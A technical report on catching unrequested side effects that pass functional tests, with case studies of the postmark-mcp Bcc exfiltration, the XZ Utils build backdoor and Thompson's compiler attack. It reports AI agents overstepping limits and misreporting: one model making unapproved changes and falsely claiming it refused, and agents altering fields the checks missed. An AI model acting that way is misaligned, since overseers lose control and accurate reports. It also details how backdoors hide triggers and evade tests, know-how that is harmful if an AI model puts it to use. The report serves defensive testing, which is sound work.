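# Catching unrequested side effects when every functional test passes

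## What functional tests check and what they leave out

Software testing means running a program, or part of one, on chosen inputs and comparing what happens with what should happen. The thing being tested is called the component, and it can be a function, a library that other programs load, a whole application, a trained model, or an AI agent that acts on a computer. A specification states what the component should do. It is sometimes a written document, but often just the wording of a request or the tests themselves. A functional test checks that the component gives the expected output or brings about the expected result for a chosen input.

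A component can pass all its functional tests and still do something nobody asked for, such as sending data to a stranger, deleting a file or using computing power for another job. In this report, a side effect is any change, disclosure or use of resources beyond the requested result. Programmers often use the term more broadly, for anything a function does apart from returning a value. Many side effects are necessary. For example, a program that sorts a very large file may need temporary disk space. A side effect is unrequested when it is neither specified nor needed to meet the specification.

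### A converter that keeps a copy

Suppose a function has a one-sentence specification: read the PNG image at one location and save the same picture as a JPEG at another. Its author has written two lines that do this and a third that the task doesn't require.

```python
def convert(source, target):
    picture = read_png(source)
    write_jpeg(picture, target)
    copy_file(source, "shared/previews/")

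def test_convert():
    convert("in/photo.png", "out/photo.jpg")
    result = open_image("out/photo.jpg")
    assert result.format == "JPEG"
    assert result.size == (1600, 1200)
    assert looks_like(result, "in/photo.png")
```

The test checks that the new file is a JPEG, has the right dimensions and looks like the original. It passes, and similar tests with a black-and-white picture or an enormous one would pass too, because the conversion is correct.

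A tester can examine the same run with a state comparison, recording the machine's files, settings and other state before and after the function runs and listing every difference.

| Difference after the run | Does the specification ask for it or need it? |
|---|---|
| New file `out/photo.jpg` | Yes, this is the requested result |
| New access time on `in/photo.png` | Yes, the function has to read the file |
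| New file `shared/previews/photo.png` | No |

The tester did not have to suspect the previews folder to find the copy. But the tester does have to separate side effects from routine changes, since a real machine constantly updates clocks, logs and caches. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, built a state comparison for databases in which AI agents work, and had to exempt columns that change by themselves, such as timestamps. A state comparison can also miss side effects. A copy sent over the network may change no local file, and a file that the function creates and deletes before the second recording does not show up. Catching these requires an action log, which records each command, file access, tool call or network connection during the run.

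### Why the tests pass

The copy in `shared/previews` is an unobserved effect, meaning that it happens during the test but in a place the test does not check. Adding a check for one suspicious place helps only if the side effect occurs there. The harm checks in DecodingTrust-Arena, a benchmark for AI agents, were written before any agent had caused harm. According to *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), a check that watches one destination path can find no harm merely because the agent took a different route.

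The component's own account of what it did is a poor substitute for checking. Khurdi gave language models a task where a change to a computer system first needed a board's approval. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the change without approval and claimed it had refused. This seems specific to one model family, because two models from other families did damage a total of 16 times on the same task and falsely claimed to have refused in only one of those cases.

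Now suppose that the function copies only pictures whose metadata contain a certain number. This is dormant behaviour, and the number is its trigger. If no test picture contains the number, the function does nothing wrong during the test, so a state comparison and an action log both correctly show no problem. A date, a user name or a phrase in a prompt can also be a trigger. A backdoor is dormant behaviour that somebody deliberately adds to serve whoever knows the trigger.

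A tester who supplies the right inputs and records everything can still miss a leak. Suppose the specification also tells the function to remove the location where the photograph was taken. The function removes it, but then chooses between two equally valid JPEG encodings based on whether the location was in a certain country. Nothing in the record of that run breaks a rule, because the function had to read the location anyway and the output is a correct JPEG in the right folder. To find the leak, the tester has to convert the same picture with two different locations and compare the files. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain in *Hyperproperties* that, for policies of this kind, whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs the system can produce.

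### "And nothing else happened"

Functional tests can miss unrequested side effects because they check only the effects someone thought of beforehand. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018) defines a test case as code that puts the program in a specific state, triggers specific behaviour and specifies the expected effects through assertions. An assertion that nothing else happened would have to cover every file, setting, account and connection within the component's reach, including those the tester has never heard of.

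Written specifications have the same problem. *"...And nothing else changes"*, by Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, describes formal specifications that become long and hard to change because their writers have no way to state that a procedure changes nothing else. A clause that states this is called a frame condition.

Khurdi's approval task shows how closely a test's result can depend on the few facts it checks. The original benchmark checked whether an incident had been reopened and whether the pending change still had its old status. In the published results, agents did damage in 58 runs of this task. In 21 of them, the agents left the status alone but altered something else, such as a description or a closing note, and the checks passed every run. In the other 37, the agents changed the status, and the checks failed every run.

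One remedy is to write down permissions as well as goals. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), each of 201 office tasks has a list of conditions for success and a separate list of changes that the user authorised. Eleven language models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, met the goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs. Of those successful runs, 12.8% also contained an unauthorised change, for example a comment on an internal ticket when the user had asked only for a reply to a customer. Much of that share comes from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question. On those tasks, any change counted as a violation and the goal counted as met by default. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the share was 4.1%. The list of permissions is only as good as its writer's idea of what a user allows, but testers can use it to judge changes that nobody foresaw, which they cannot do with the conditions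 for success.

### How much more testing can rule out

More tests help expose dormant behaviour when its trigger is common, but much less when it is rare. If the converter's trigger is a random 64-bit number, there are 2<sup>64</sup> possibilities, about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. A machine that tests a billion different values a second would cover 0.17% of them in a year and need 585 years to try them all. A thousand such machines could finish in about seven months, but the backdoor's author can double the trigger's length to 128 bits, and a single machine would then need about 10<sup>22</sup> years.

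Testers can also ask a more modest question: given a row of clean results, how often might the bad event still happen? If it has probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, then *n* clean runs in a row have probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients use 3/*n* as the upper limit on the complication rate. This shortcut sets the limit too high for small samples. For five clean cases it gives 60%, while Khurdi's exact calculation gives 45.1%. For a thousand clean conversions, both methods give about 0.3%, so a service that converts a million pictures a day could still be copying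 3,000 of them. The tester would need three million clean runs to lower the limit to one in a million.

The formula assumes that trials are independent and have a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, states. The limit therefore holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Tests on a thousand holiday photographs are weak evidence about medical scans and no evidence about a picture that somebody has prepared to contain the trigger. The function makes its copy every time it receives such a picture, even though the 0.3% limit still holds for random holiday photographs.

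*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who see "zero events" to ask how thorough the detection methods were. The original converter copies every picture it handles, yet a thousand runs of its test suite would detect no bad events. A tester who then applied the formula would be wrong by a factor of more than 300.

Components that behave partly at random need repeated test runs, even on a single input. Khurdi ran AI agents many times on each task and found no combination of model and task that did damage on every run. Among the 13 combinations in the main pool that sometimes did damage, a single run did none 80% of the time on average. The figure was 57.5% in a smaller pool of five, which used models that had played no part in designing the tasks. Khurdi built the tasks to go wrong at intermediate rates, so neither figure applies to everyday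 work, but the number of runs needed at a given rate can still be calculated. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage in 5 of 32 runs of the approval task. At that rate, a tester needs about 18 runs before the chance of seeing no damage falls below 5%.

### Why full code coverage does not close the gap

Code coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests execute. The converter scores 100% because its test runs all three lines, including the one that makes the copy.

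Coverage can expose a crude trigger. If the copying line sits behind an `if` that no test satisfies, the coverage report lists the line as never executed, and a reviewer may wonder what it is for. But a new test that satisfies the `if` would take it off that list, even if the test checks only the JPEG. The author can also avoid the branch, for instance by calculating the destination folder from the picture's metadata so that every value except the trigger gives a folder that does not exist. Every test then executes the copying line, and the copy fails silently unless the metadata contains the trigger.

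Studies of real software have measured how often tests execute code without checking it. In *Covered Is Not Checked*, Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026) reversed each decision that the tests exercised in eleven Java projects. For 18% of the covered outcomes, no test failed. Not all of these are real weaknesses, because in a sample of 22, about a third of the reversals left the program's results unchanged.

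Vera-Pérez and colleagues removed the whole body of one method (a function that belongs to a class) at a time across 21 Java projects. For 2,540 of the 28,808 methods that the tests executed, or 9%, no test failed when the body was removed. The rate was highest in SCIFIO, a library that reads and writes scientific image formats, at 46%. Most of the methods behind that figure insert metadata into DICOM files, a format for medical images, and the tests never check those values. The researchers also made 7,598 smaller changes to this metadata code, and the tests caught none of them.

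These experiments concern missing or faulty behaviour, not added behaviour. But if tests still pass after an effect is removed, they cannot reveal its presence. The converter's suite, for example, passes with or without the copying line. This suggests searching for unrequested actions by deleting pieces of code one at a time and inspecting those whose removal makes no test fail. However, many of the pieces found this way are harmless. When Vera-Pérez and colleagues went through 101 such methods with developers, the developers considered only 30 worth the extra testing.

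Some researchers have tried to design coverage measures that account for what tests check. State coverage, which *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) traces to Ken Koster, is the percentage of output and side-effect variables that the tests check. It is better than plain coverage for catching unrequested side effects, but it counts only variables in the program, so it leaves out effects such as a stray file on a disk.

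Tests written by a language model raise a further problem because the model usually works from the code itself. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examined 101,123 tests from eleven models. Coverage was useful for comparing models when the code could be assumed correct and the tests were meant to catch later mistakes, but it was an unreliable guide to whether the tests would find a fault that might already be in the code. A converter that already makes its extra copy when the model reads the code is much like the second case.

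### Planted, accidental and learned side effects

The way a side effect got into the code partly determines which methods might find it. Some side effects are planted, like the backdoor in the compression library XZ Utils. Whoever plants one may well read the test suite before choosing where to hide it or what will trigger it, so random inputs and many clean runs offer little protection.

A side effect can also be accidental. The copying line might be left over from debugging, or the library that reads PNG files might keep previews by default. Since nobody has tried to hide the effect, it will often occur on ordinary inputs, and a state comparison over a few ordinary runs may be enough to find it.

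Learned side effects arise in trained components, such as language models. Training adjusts a model to raise a score, which is in effect a functional test. Actions that the score does not measure go unpenalised, and actions that happen to raise it become more likely. The resulting behaviour is not in any line of source code that a reviewer could read or delete, and it may appear on only some runs.

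The categories overlap. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by tampering with its training data. The unauthorised changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough* are accidents from the user's point of view, since the models overreached while trying to help with harmless requests. But the tendency to overreach presumably came from training.

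## An email tool that secretly copied every message

The real software package postmark-mcp let AI assistants send email, and for fifteen versions it did only that. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of each message to the package's publisher, doing to emails what the invented converter does to pictures.

The publisher distributed the tool through npm, a public registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages with a single command. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* that the registry holds more than 3.57 million packages and that packages get very little checking before publication.

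The "mcp" in the name stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI assistants to other software. An MCP server is a program that gives an assistant a set of tools, such as `sendEmail`, each with named inputs. The assistant fills in the inputs, and the server does the work with all the permissions of the user who installed it. This server passed the message to Postmark, a commercial service that delivers email for other companies' programs. A request to Postmark can include a blind copy (Bcc) to an extra address that the other recipients can't see.

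### What happened

The publisher uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released version 1.0.16 two days later, according to The Hacker News. The security company Koi discovered the copying and asked the publisher to explain it. The publisher did not reply but deleted the package, which had disappeared from npm by 25 September. Existing installations would still send blind copies until users uninstalled the package. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, appeared on 26 September.

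Koi warned that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. This one became malicious after two days, and the altered versions were on npm for about eight days.

Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, and The Hacker News reported a total of 1,643. The number of victims is much less certain. Koi guessed that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use and counted each as one organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day, which gave about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. Downloads are a weak basis for this estimate because one user can download a package many times.

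Postmark said it had no involvement with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident. Its server was available on GitHub, a site for sharing source code. According to Koi, the package's publisher copied that code, put it on npm under the same name and later added the extra line.

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* reprints the code of version 1.0.18. The Bcc line is in the request that `sendEmail` prepares for Postmark. A second tool, which sends messages from stored templates, has no Bcc line, so the package copied every ordinary message but no template messages. The notable difference Snyk reported between 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 was two lines, the Bcc line and a harmless one that directs replies to the sender.

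### Why ordinary tests pass

Suppose a tester asks an assistant to email an invoice to Ana. The assistant calls `sendEmail` with Ana's address, a subject and the text. The tool has no input for blind copies, so a log of the assistant's tool calls looks normal. The server then adds the Bcc and sends the request to Postmark, which accepts it because Bcc is a valid field.

Postmark's reply doesn't show the secret copy either. The example reply in Postmark's *Email API* contains the recipient, the time, a message number, an error code of zero and the word "OK". The server then reports success, naming only Ana and the subject. Ana receives the right message with no mention of the other recipient, so even a test that sends a real email and reads her inbox would pass.

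Most tests don't go that far, because developers prefer not to send real email each time they run them. Instead, they replace the email service with a fake that returns a prepared answer. One test in Docs.rs' *postmark 2.0.1*, the documentation of a Postmark client for Rust, sets up a fake server that returns success for any request of the right kind to the right path, even if the request has an extra Bcc field. Postmark also offers a test token, described in its *Send email with API*, that lets developers check that their data is valid without delivering anything, but a message with an unwanted blind copy is still valid data.

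The copy is therefore an unobserved effect, and every call to `sendEmail` produces it.

### Comparing the whole request

The fake email service can also record what it receives. The first test below checks the fields a developer would think of. The second compares the entire request with the expected one. Both are in Python to match the converter, although the package was in JavaScript.

```python
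postmark = FakePostmark()    # records requests, always replies "OK"
reply = send_email(postmark, to="ana@example.com",
                   subject="Invoice", text="Due on Friday")
request = postmark.last_request

def test_selected_fields():
    assert request["To"] == "ana@example.com"
    assert request["Subject"] == "Invoice"
    assert request["TextBody"] == "Due on Friday"
    assert "Email sent successfully" in reply

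def test_whole_request():
    assert len(postmark.requests) == 1
    assert request == {
        "From": "billing@example.com",    # the default sender
        "To": "ana@example.com",
        "Subject": "Invoice",
        "TextBody": "Due on Friday",
        "MessageStream": "outbound",
        "TrackOpens": True,
        "TrackLinks": "HtmlAndText",
    }
```

Both tests pass with version 1.0.15. With 1.0.18, the first still passes, but the second fails and reports two unexpected fields, `Bcc` and `ReplyTo`. The equality check acts as a small frame condition because it allows no fields in the request beyond the seven listed.

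The test also fails when a change is harmless. A developer would probably look at `ReplyTo`, decide it is fine and add it to the expected request. Someone who gets used to updating the expected request after every failure could add the Bcc too, without questioning it.

The stricter test checks only what reaches the fake service, so it would miss a copy sent directly to another server unless it also blocked or recorded all other connections. The publisher could also have hidden the Bcc from the test, for instance by leaving it out whenever the recipient's address ended in `example.com`, which is reserved for examples and common in tests. The publisher would have been very unlikely to include such a test in the package, so users would have had to write it themselves.

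### Permitted hosts and permission to send email

A common safeguard against data theft is to let a component connect only to a list of permitted network hosts. For an email tool that uses Postmark, that list has to include Postmark's server, and this package needed no other host to steal messages. It sent one request, and Postmark delivered both the message and the copy.

Snyk's advice to block outgoing connections to the publisher's domain would not have stopped the copies, because the victim's computer never connected to that domain. A list of permitted hosts stops a package from sending data straight to an unknown server, but it offers little protection when a permitted service can forward data to anyone.

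Postmark has since introduced a different kind of list, which customers can use to restrict which machines may send email through their accounts. This helps when somebody steals an account's token and uses it on another machine. It would not have stopped the altered package, because the package ran on the customer's own machine, which would have been on the list.

Permissions fail here in much the same way. The tool needs permission to send email, and that permission also covers blind copies. A type that declares only that a function may use the network would not reveal the copying either. Asking the user to approve each message doesn't help if the approval screen shows the inputs the assistant filled in, because the server adds the Bcc afterwards.

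A useful permission would have to list the allowed recipients, and something other than the package would have to enforce it. For example, a relay between the package and Postmark could reject any message whose To, Cc and Bcc addresses differ from those the user approved.

### Comparing versions and reading the log

Anyone who compared the code of versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would have seen that the newer one added a stranger's email address. But many users had no occasion to compare them. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) notes that users commonly run MCP servers with the latest version enabled, and that those who did so here began leaking email without knowing it. Pinning the version at 1.0.15 would have kept the address out until the user chose to upgrade, and given them a chance to check the new code first.

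A tester can also compare behaviour by running both versions on the same inputs. This needs no written specification, since the old version's behaviour serves as the expected result. Whether it works depends on what the tester records. Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues (2026), in *Preflight*, built a system that finds which functions of a package an application uses, has a language model write small programs that call them, and runs old and new versions in an isolated environment. It reduces each run to a set *F* of observed capabilities, such as network addresses contacted, files written and programs started, and then computes what is new:

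Δ = *F*(new version) \ *F*(old version)

Both versions of postmark-mcp need to contact only Postmark, so comparing the services they contact would show no difference. To detect the Bcc, the comparison would have to include the contents of the requests, as the stricter test does. Even then, it would show no difference if the publisher had included the Bcc from the first version. Jandali and colleagues caution that an earlier version is only a reference and may not be harmless.

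The email provider's sending log can also reveal the blind copy, because Postmark needs the recipient's address to deliver it. Both Postmark and Koi told affected users to check their email logs. This check works even if nobody has examined the package, but only after the messages have gone out, and someone has to notice the unrequested recipient.

Koi discovered the copying after its automated risk engine flagged suspicious changes in the package's behaviour in version 1.0.16 and its researchers examined the code. Koi sells this detection service and does not explain how the engine recognised the change or say how often it flags harmless updates.

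### How reliable automated detection is

Other researchers have measured both detection and false alarms. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, Wyss, Tassio and colleagues (2025) extracted the new code in each update and asked a language model whether it was malicious. They compared this method with RogueOne, an earlier tool that traces how data flows through a program. Guo and colleagues tested detectors on whole packages. One of these, IntelGuard, gives a language model reports of known attacks to compare the code with. Another, Packj, can run a package and trace its actions.

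| Method | Malicious cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on updates (Wyss and colleagues) | 209 of 209 | 8 of 2,000 (0.4%) |
| RogueOne on updates (Wyss and colleagues) | 39 of 44 | 124 of 1,840 (6.7%) |
| IntelGuard on whole packages (Guo and colleagues) | 93.8% of 6,420 | 108 of 7,288 (1.5%) |
| Packj, running whole packages (Guo and colleagues) | 95.5% of 6,420 | 4,656 of 7,288 (64%) |
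| Preflight on packages as used by an application (Jandali and colleagues) | 4 of 5 | 0 of 100 |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because 163 of the 209 cases were altered copies of well-known packages that apparently came from a single campaign and ran similar cryptocurrency-mining scripts. The other 46 were distinct malicious updates. Wyss and colleagues also got attacks past GPT-4o by scattering the malicious statements through a large update and disguising the names they used. The publisher of postmark-mcp did neither, so a model reading the two changed lines would have had a good chance of spotting the address.

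Preflight's results come from a small sample. It missed only one case, an application that never used the compromised part of the package. One of its four detections was based on three network addresses, two of which belonged to the test environment. It raised no false alarms in 100 packages, but by the 3/*n* rule the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Guo and colleagues attribute the difficulty to malicious and harmless packages calling the same system functions. A tool that flags every sensitive call catches most malware but also flags many harmless packages. The Bcc line is even harder to detect this way because it calls no function and only adds a value to a request that the package was already sending. The package also lacked the most common warning sign, a script that npm runs automatically during installation. In Guo and colleagues' collection, 72% of malicious packages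 abused such scripts, but the postmark-mcp configuration file that Snyk reprinted contains none.

Even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work at npm's scale. Wyss and colleagues cite an estimate of 674,300 updates a month. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 7 of 1,000 updates to randomly chosen packages, and at that rate it would raise about 4,700 false alarms a month. When they ran the system on live updates for almost three months, they limited the load by examining only packages with more than 100,000 weekly downloads. It flagged 7 of 7,661 updates, and they confirmed none of the 7 as malicious. The system would not have examined postmark-mcp, which had 1,500 downloads a week.

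## Backdoors added when software is built: XZ Utils and Thompson's compiler

Anyone who opened the code of postmark-mcp could read the line that copied the emails. With compiled software, programmers write source code, but users run an executable, a file of processor instructions that a compiler produces from that source. The process of turning source files into installable software is called a build. An attacker who interferes with the build can add a backdoor to the program while leaving the source that reviewers read clean, or nearly so.

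In 2024, the build process for XZ Utils added a backdoor to the compiled software. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, had described a more extreme version in 1984, a backdoor that people could not find even by reviewing all the source code.

### How a compression library got into the login service

XZ Utils compresses and decompresses files. Its library, liblzma, lets other programs read and write the compressed format. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora package thousands of programs for their users, and they rely on XZ Utils to unpack source code.

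SSH is the usual way to log in to a Linux machine over a network, and `sshd` is the program that accepts or refuses each login. `sshd` does not use liblzma itself, but Debian and several other distributions modify it so that it can report to systemd, the program that starts and supervises other services. The modified `sshd` loads the libsystemd library to do this, and libsystemd loads liblzma. Code in liblzma, a compression library, could therefore run inside `sshd`.

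A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent years earning the XZ project's trust and became a maintainer who could publish releases. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in early 2024, contained a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on a machine through its login service. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, exposed it on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), when few distributions had included it outside their pre-release versions.

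The backdoor came in two parts. Most of the hostile code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. A project that reads compressed data needs damaged and unusual samples for its tests, so more unreadable files did not look out of place. None of the tests in version 5.6.0 used the disguised files.

The other part was a script that unpacked the hidden code and added it to liblzma. It began with a change found only in the release archives, the packed copies of the source that maintainers publish for each version. Julien Malka's *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (2025) shows this change, which added fewer than 30 lines to one build file, some of them harmless-looking comments. Anyone who built from the repository got a clean library, but many distributions built from the archives.

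### Why the tests passed

The backdoor did not change compression or decompression, so a test that compresses a file, decompresses it and compares the result with the original passes with both the altered library and the clean one.

Many people who might have tested the library more thoroughly had a copy without the hostile code. The script added the code only on Linux with a 64-bit Intel-compatible processor and the usual GNU compiler and linker, and only during the build of a Debian package or an RPM package, the format used by Fedora and its relatives. A developer who compiled the same archive by hand got a clean library. Freund thought the packaging condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

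Once it was in the library, the code needed further conditions to run fully. The program that loaded it had to be `/usr/sbin/sshd`. XZ's own test programs have other names, so even running the test suite on the backdoored library would not have activated it. `TERM`, which names the terminal type, had to be unset. That is normal for a service that starts automatically, but not for a program that a developer starts from a terminal. The code also stayed inactive when certain debugging variables were set, and it appeared to detect some debuggers, so a tester who used these tools would have seen less of what it did.

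Tests of `sshd` would have passed too. When a user logged in with a key, the backdoor intercepted the function that checks it and then called the normal cryptographic library, presumably so that ordinary logins kept working. Logins still succeeded with the right key and failed with a wrong one. The final trigger was the attacker's secret key, which, like the invented converter's 128-bit number, a tester could not guess.

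### The half-second delay

Freund found the backdoor by accident. Over several weeks, he had noticed that SSH logins used a lot of processor time on machines running Debian's development version, and he had seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. When he timed a login with a user name that did not exist, the refusal took 0.299 seconds with the clean library and 0.807 seconds with the backdoored one.

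Both attempts ended with the same message, "Permission denied", so a test that compared outputs would have passed both. The client also used the same amount of processor time in each attempt, 0.202 seconds, which suggested that the server caused the delay.

The delay appeared even when `sshd` was not accepting logins. Starting the program with an option that made it exit at once took about 0.5 seconds under the conditions the backdoor was designed for, but about 0.01 seconds if `TERM`, the variable that names the terminal, was set. Nothing a login server does explains that difference. Freund recorded the processor's path through the code in both situations and looked for the point where the paths separated. The slow step was the backdoor's search through the tables of function names in memory for the function it was meant to replace.

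The Valgrind errors occurred because the injected code relied on a particular arrangement of memory that some configurations didn't use. The attacker tried to work around these errors in version 5.6.1 and discussed the supposed fixes on public mailing lists.

The half-second delay exposed the backdoor because running time includes all the work a program does, even in places no tester thought to check. No functional test played a part in the discovery. The delay was itself an unrequested side effect, and it did not depend on the attacker's key. The code that gave access was dormant, but its setup ran every time the server started under the right conditions.

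A tester who compares two versions of a component, as in the postmark-mcp case, can also time many runs of each and investigate any increase. Most increases have harmless causes. A new feature, an extra security check or a busy disk can all slow a login, and timing alone does not show the cause. Freund had to trace the machine's execution to find out why his logins were slow, and at first he thought someone had compromised Debian's package rather than XZ itself.

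A more efficient backdoor might also have gone unnoticed. A five-millisecond delay would have been hard to distinguish from the normal variation between logins, and the blind copy in postmark-mcp added almost no work for the user's computer. This case also doesn't show how often timing exposes a backdoor, since people know about XZ because it was slow. Malka attributes the discovery to Freund's diligence, and maybe luck.

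### Thompson's self-copying compiler

Thompson described his attack in "Reflections on Trusting Trust", his Turing Award lecture. The attack works because compilers are programs too. A C compiler is often written in C, so its developers use the existing compiler to build the next one. The following Python sketch shows the altered compiler.

```python
def compile(source):
    if is_login_program(source):
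        source = add_secret_password(source)
    if is_compiler(source):
        source = add_both_if_blocks(source)
    return translate(source)
```

The attack takes three steps:

1. The attacker adds the first `if` block to the compiler's source. Any login program built with this compiler accepts a secret password, although the login program's own source is clean. Somebody who reads the compiler's source can still see the addition.
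2. The attacker adds the second `if` block. When this compiler builds a compiler, it inserts both blocks into the result.
3. The attacker builds the altered compiler once, installs the executable and restores the original source. Whenever somebody later builds a compiler from the clean source, the installed one puts both blocks back.

From then on, the source code of both programs is clean, but the backdoor survives every rebuild. Functional tests pass because the compiler translates all other programs correctly and the login program still accepts correct passwords and rejects wrong ones. Thompson also altered the disassembler, the tool that displays an executable's instructions in readable form, so it would not show the additions.

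About ten years earlier, in a 1974 security evaluation of the Multics operating system, Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described a compiler that could maintain its own backdoor.

Thompson actually used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, but never released the compiler outside the company. David A. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, once believed that nobody had detected it, but later corrected this. Thompson wrote in 2021 that a bug had made the compiler one byte longer each time it was recompiled. The victims noticed the growth and experimented until they broke the part that copied itself. Thompson was not sure whether they ever realised what was happening. As with XZ, the first clue was a small overhead that nobody could explain. A careful attacker can avoid the growth in size, and the attack's source code, which Russ Cox published with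 notes in 2023, does not have the bug.

Other attackers have tampered with programming tools on a much larger scale. In 2015, developers who had installed a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming environment, unknowingly put malicious code into their iPhone apps. The security company FireEye estimated that this affected more than 4,000 apps. Wheeler also cites the programmer Mike Stute's account of a compiler that a former graduate student had altered to reinfect itself and open a backdoor in the login program. This would be a malicious use of Thompson's full method, but the account rests on one person's memory.

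### Rebuilding a program to check it

People who download an executable normally have to trust whoever built it, but reproducible builds let them check it. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Holger Levsen, 2026) defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce bit-for-bit identical files. Several people can then build the same package on separate machines and compare the results. If an intruder has altered the official build machine, its executable will differ from the others.

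Builds without malicious changes often differ too. Many programs include the time of the build or the name of the folder they were built in, and Levsen lists these as the most common obstacles. Developers have to remove such differences first, because otherwise a malicious change would be hard to tell from the harmless ones.

Debian has made the most visible progress. Its service reproduce.debian.net recreates the recorded build environment for each published package and tries to produce the same file again. In May 2026, Debian's release team announced that Debian must ship reproducible packages (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Debian's software now keeps a package out of the next release if it is new and fails this test, or if it used to pass and no longer does. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and older packages that have never passed may stay for now.

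Results elsewhere are mixed. A monthly bulletin from the Reproducible Builds project (Reproducible Builds, 2026) summarises two studies. Jens Dietrich, Spencer Sun and colleagues used two automatic rebuilding tools to examine 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. Denise Nanni, Julien Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps from the F-Droid store, all of which had been reproducible when F-Droid published them.

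| Software | Bit-for-bit identical |
|---|---|
| Debian's next release, forky, for 64-bit PCs (Levsen) | 97.2% |
| Debian's current release, trixie, for 64-bit PCs (Levsen) | 95.6% |
| Security updates to trixie, for 64-bit PCs (Levsen) | 82.7% |
| PyPI packages rebuilt with macaron (Reproducible Builds) | 15.4% |
| PyPI packages rebuilt with oss-rebuild (Reproducible Builds) | 19.1% |
| F-Droid apps, previously reproducible (Reproducible Builds) | about 78% |

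The F-Droid figure combines two results. The researchers could rebuild 83% of the apps, and 94% of those came out identical. Missing dependencies (other software that the build needs) caused 76% of the failures to rebuild, so a check that works at publication may be impossible a few years later.

The low PyPI figures mostly reflect harmless differences. Dietrich and colleagues wrote a tool that applies fixed rules to remove such differences before the comparison. Among rebuilds from equivalent source, 60.2% of those from macaron and 78.9% of those from oss-rebuild then counted as equivalent to the published packages. This makes the check usable for far more packages, but users have to trust that the rules never remove a difference that matters.

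Even Debian's 97.2% leaves 512 source packages whose executables do not match. An attacker who controlled a build machine could target one of these, because a mismatch there would attract little attention. The figures also come from rebuilding machines run by Debian's own contributors. Levsen asks others to set up their own machines so that users do not have to trust only him.

### Which checks would have exposed XZ

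Reproducible builds alone would not have exposed the XZ backdoor. Every rebuilder would have started from the same release archive and, under the same packaging conditions, produced the same backdoored library, so comparing their builds would have shown no difference.

Comparing the release archive with the repository is useful because the build file differed between them. The comparison is difficult, though, because maintainers often add generated files to an archive, such as manuals and ready-made configuration scripts, so many legitimate archives also differ from their repositories. A reviewer also has to know which state of the repository to compare. Reproducible Builds describes a study by Yan Li, Nan Jiang and colleagues, who tried to match 2,984 Python packages to their repositories. The usual method, which relies on version labels, worked for 85% of them. For the rest, reviewers would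 have had to consider more than 10.3 million recorded changes. Matching file contents instead reduced this to fewer than 65,000.

Malka, who helps develop the Linux distribution NixOS, proposes instead that a distribution build the package once from the archive and once from the repository, then compare the executables. Extra manuals don't change the executables, but extra code in the library does. This requires a package that builds reproducibly, as XZ did in all 17 versions of the NixOS package collection that Malka sampled from 2017 to 2023.

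When Malka tried the method on XZ 5.6.1, the library built from the archive was identical to the one built from the repository. The backdoor had stayed inactive because NixOS does not build Debian or RPM packages. After Malka set the variable that indicates an RPM build, the library from the archive was 258 kilobytes and the one from the repository was 210. The larger library also contained the function `_get_cpuid`, a known part of the backdoor.

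So the method would have worked on Debian or Fedora, where the build conditions were met, but not on NixOS as it normally runs. Malka acknowledges this in a footnote and calls his title a little catchy. The comparison would also have found nothing if the attacker had put the altered build file in the repository. But anyone reading the project's changes could then have seen the file, which is presumably why the attacker left it out.

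Debian has begun to check its source archives as well. Reproducible Builds (2025) reports on orig-check, a service that tries to regenerate the original source archives and compares them with the ones Debian ships. It is now part of a wider service that, according to Debian, compares source packages with their upstreams (the projects they come from) or with their git repositories. In the XZ case, Debian used the archive that the project had published, so a second copy downloaded from the project would have been identical. Only a comparison with the repository's contents would have revealed the altered file.

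A build system can also block the backdoor without recognising it. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes sandboxing the phases of a build from one another, and shows that this keeps the backdoor out of liblzma. The attack depended on taking code from test files and adding it to the library, which a legitimate build of a compression library has no need to do. Like the list of permitted changes for office tasks, this restriction doesn't require anyone to predict the attack.

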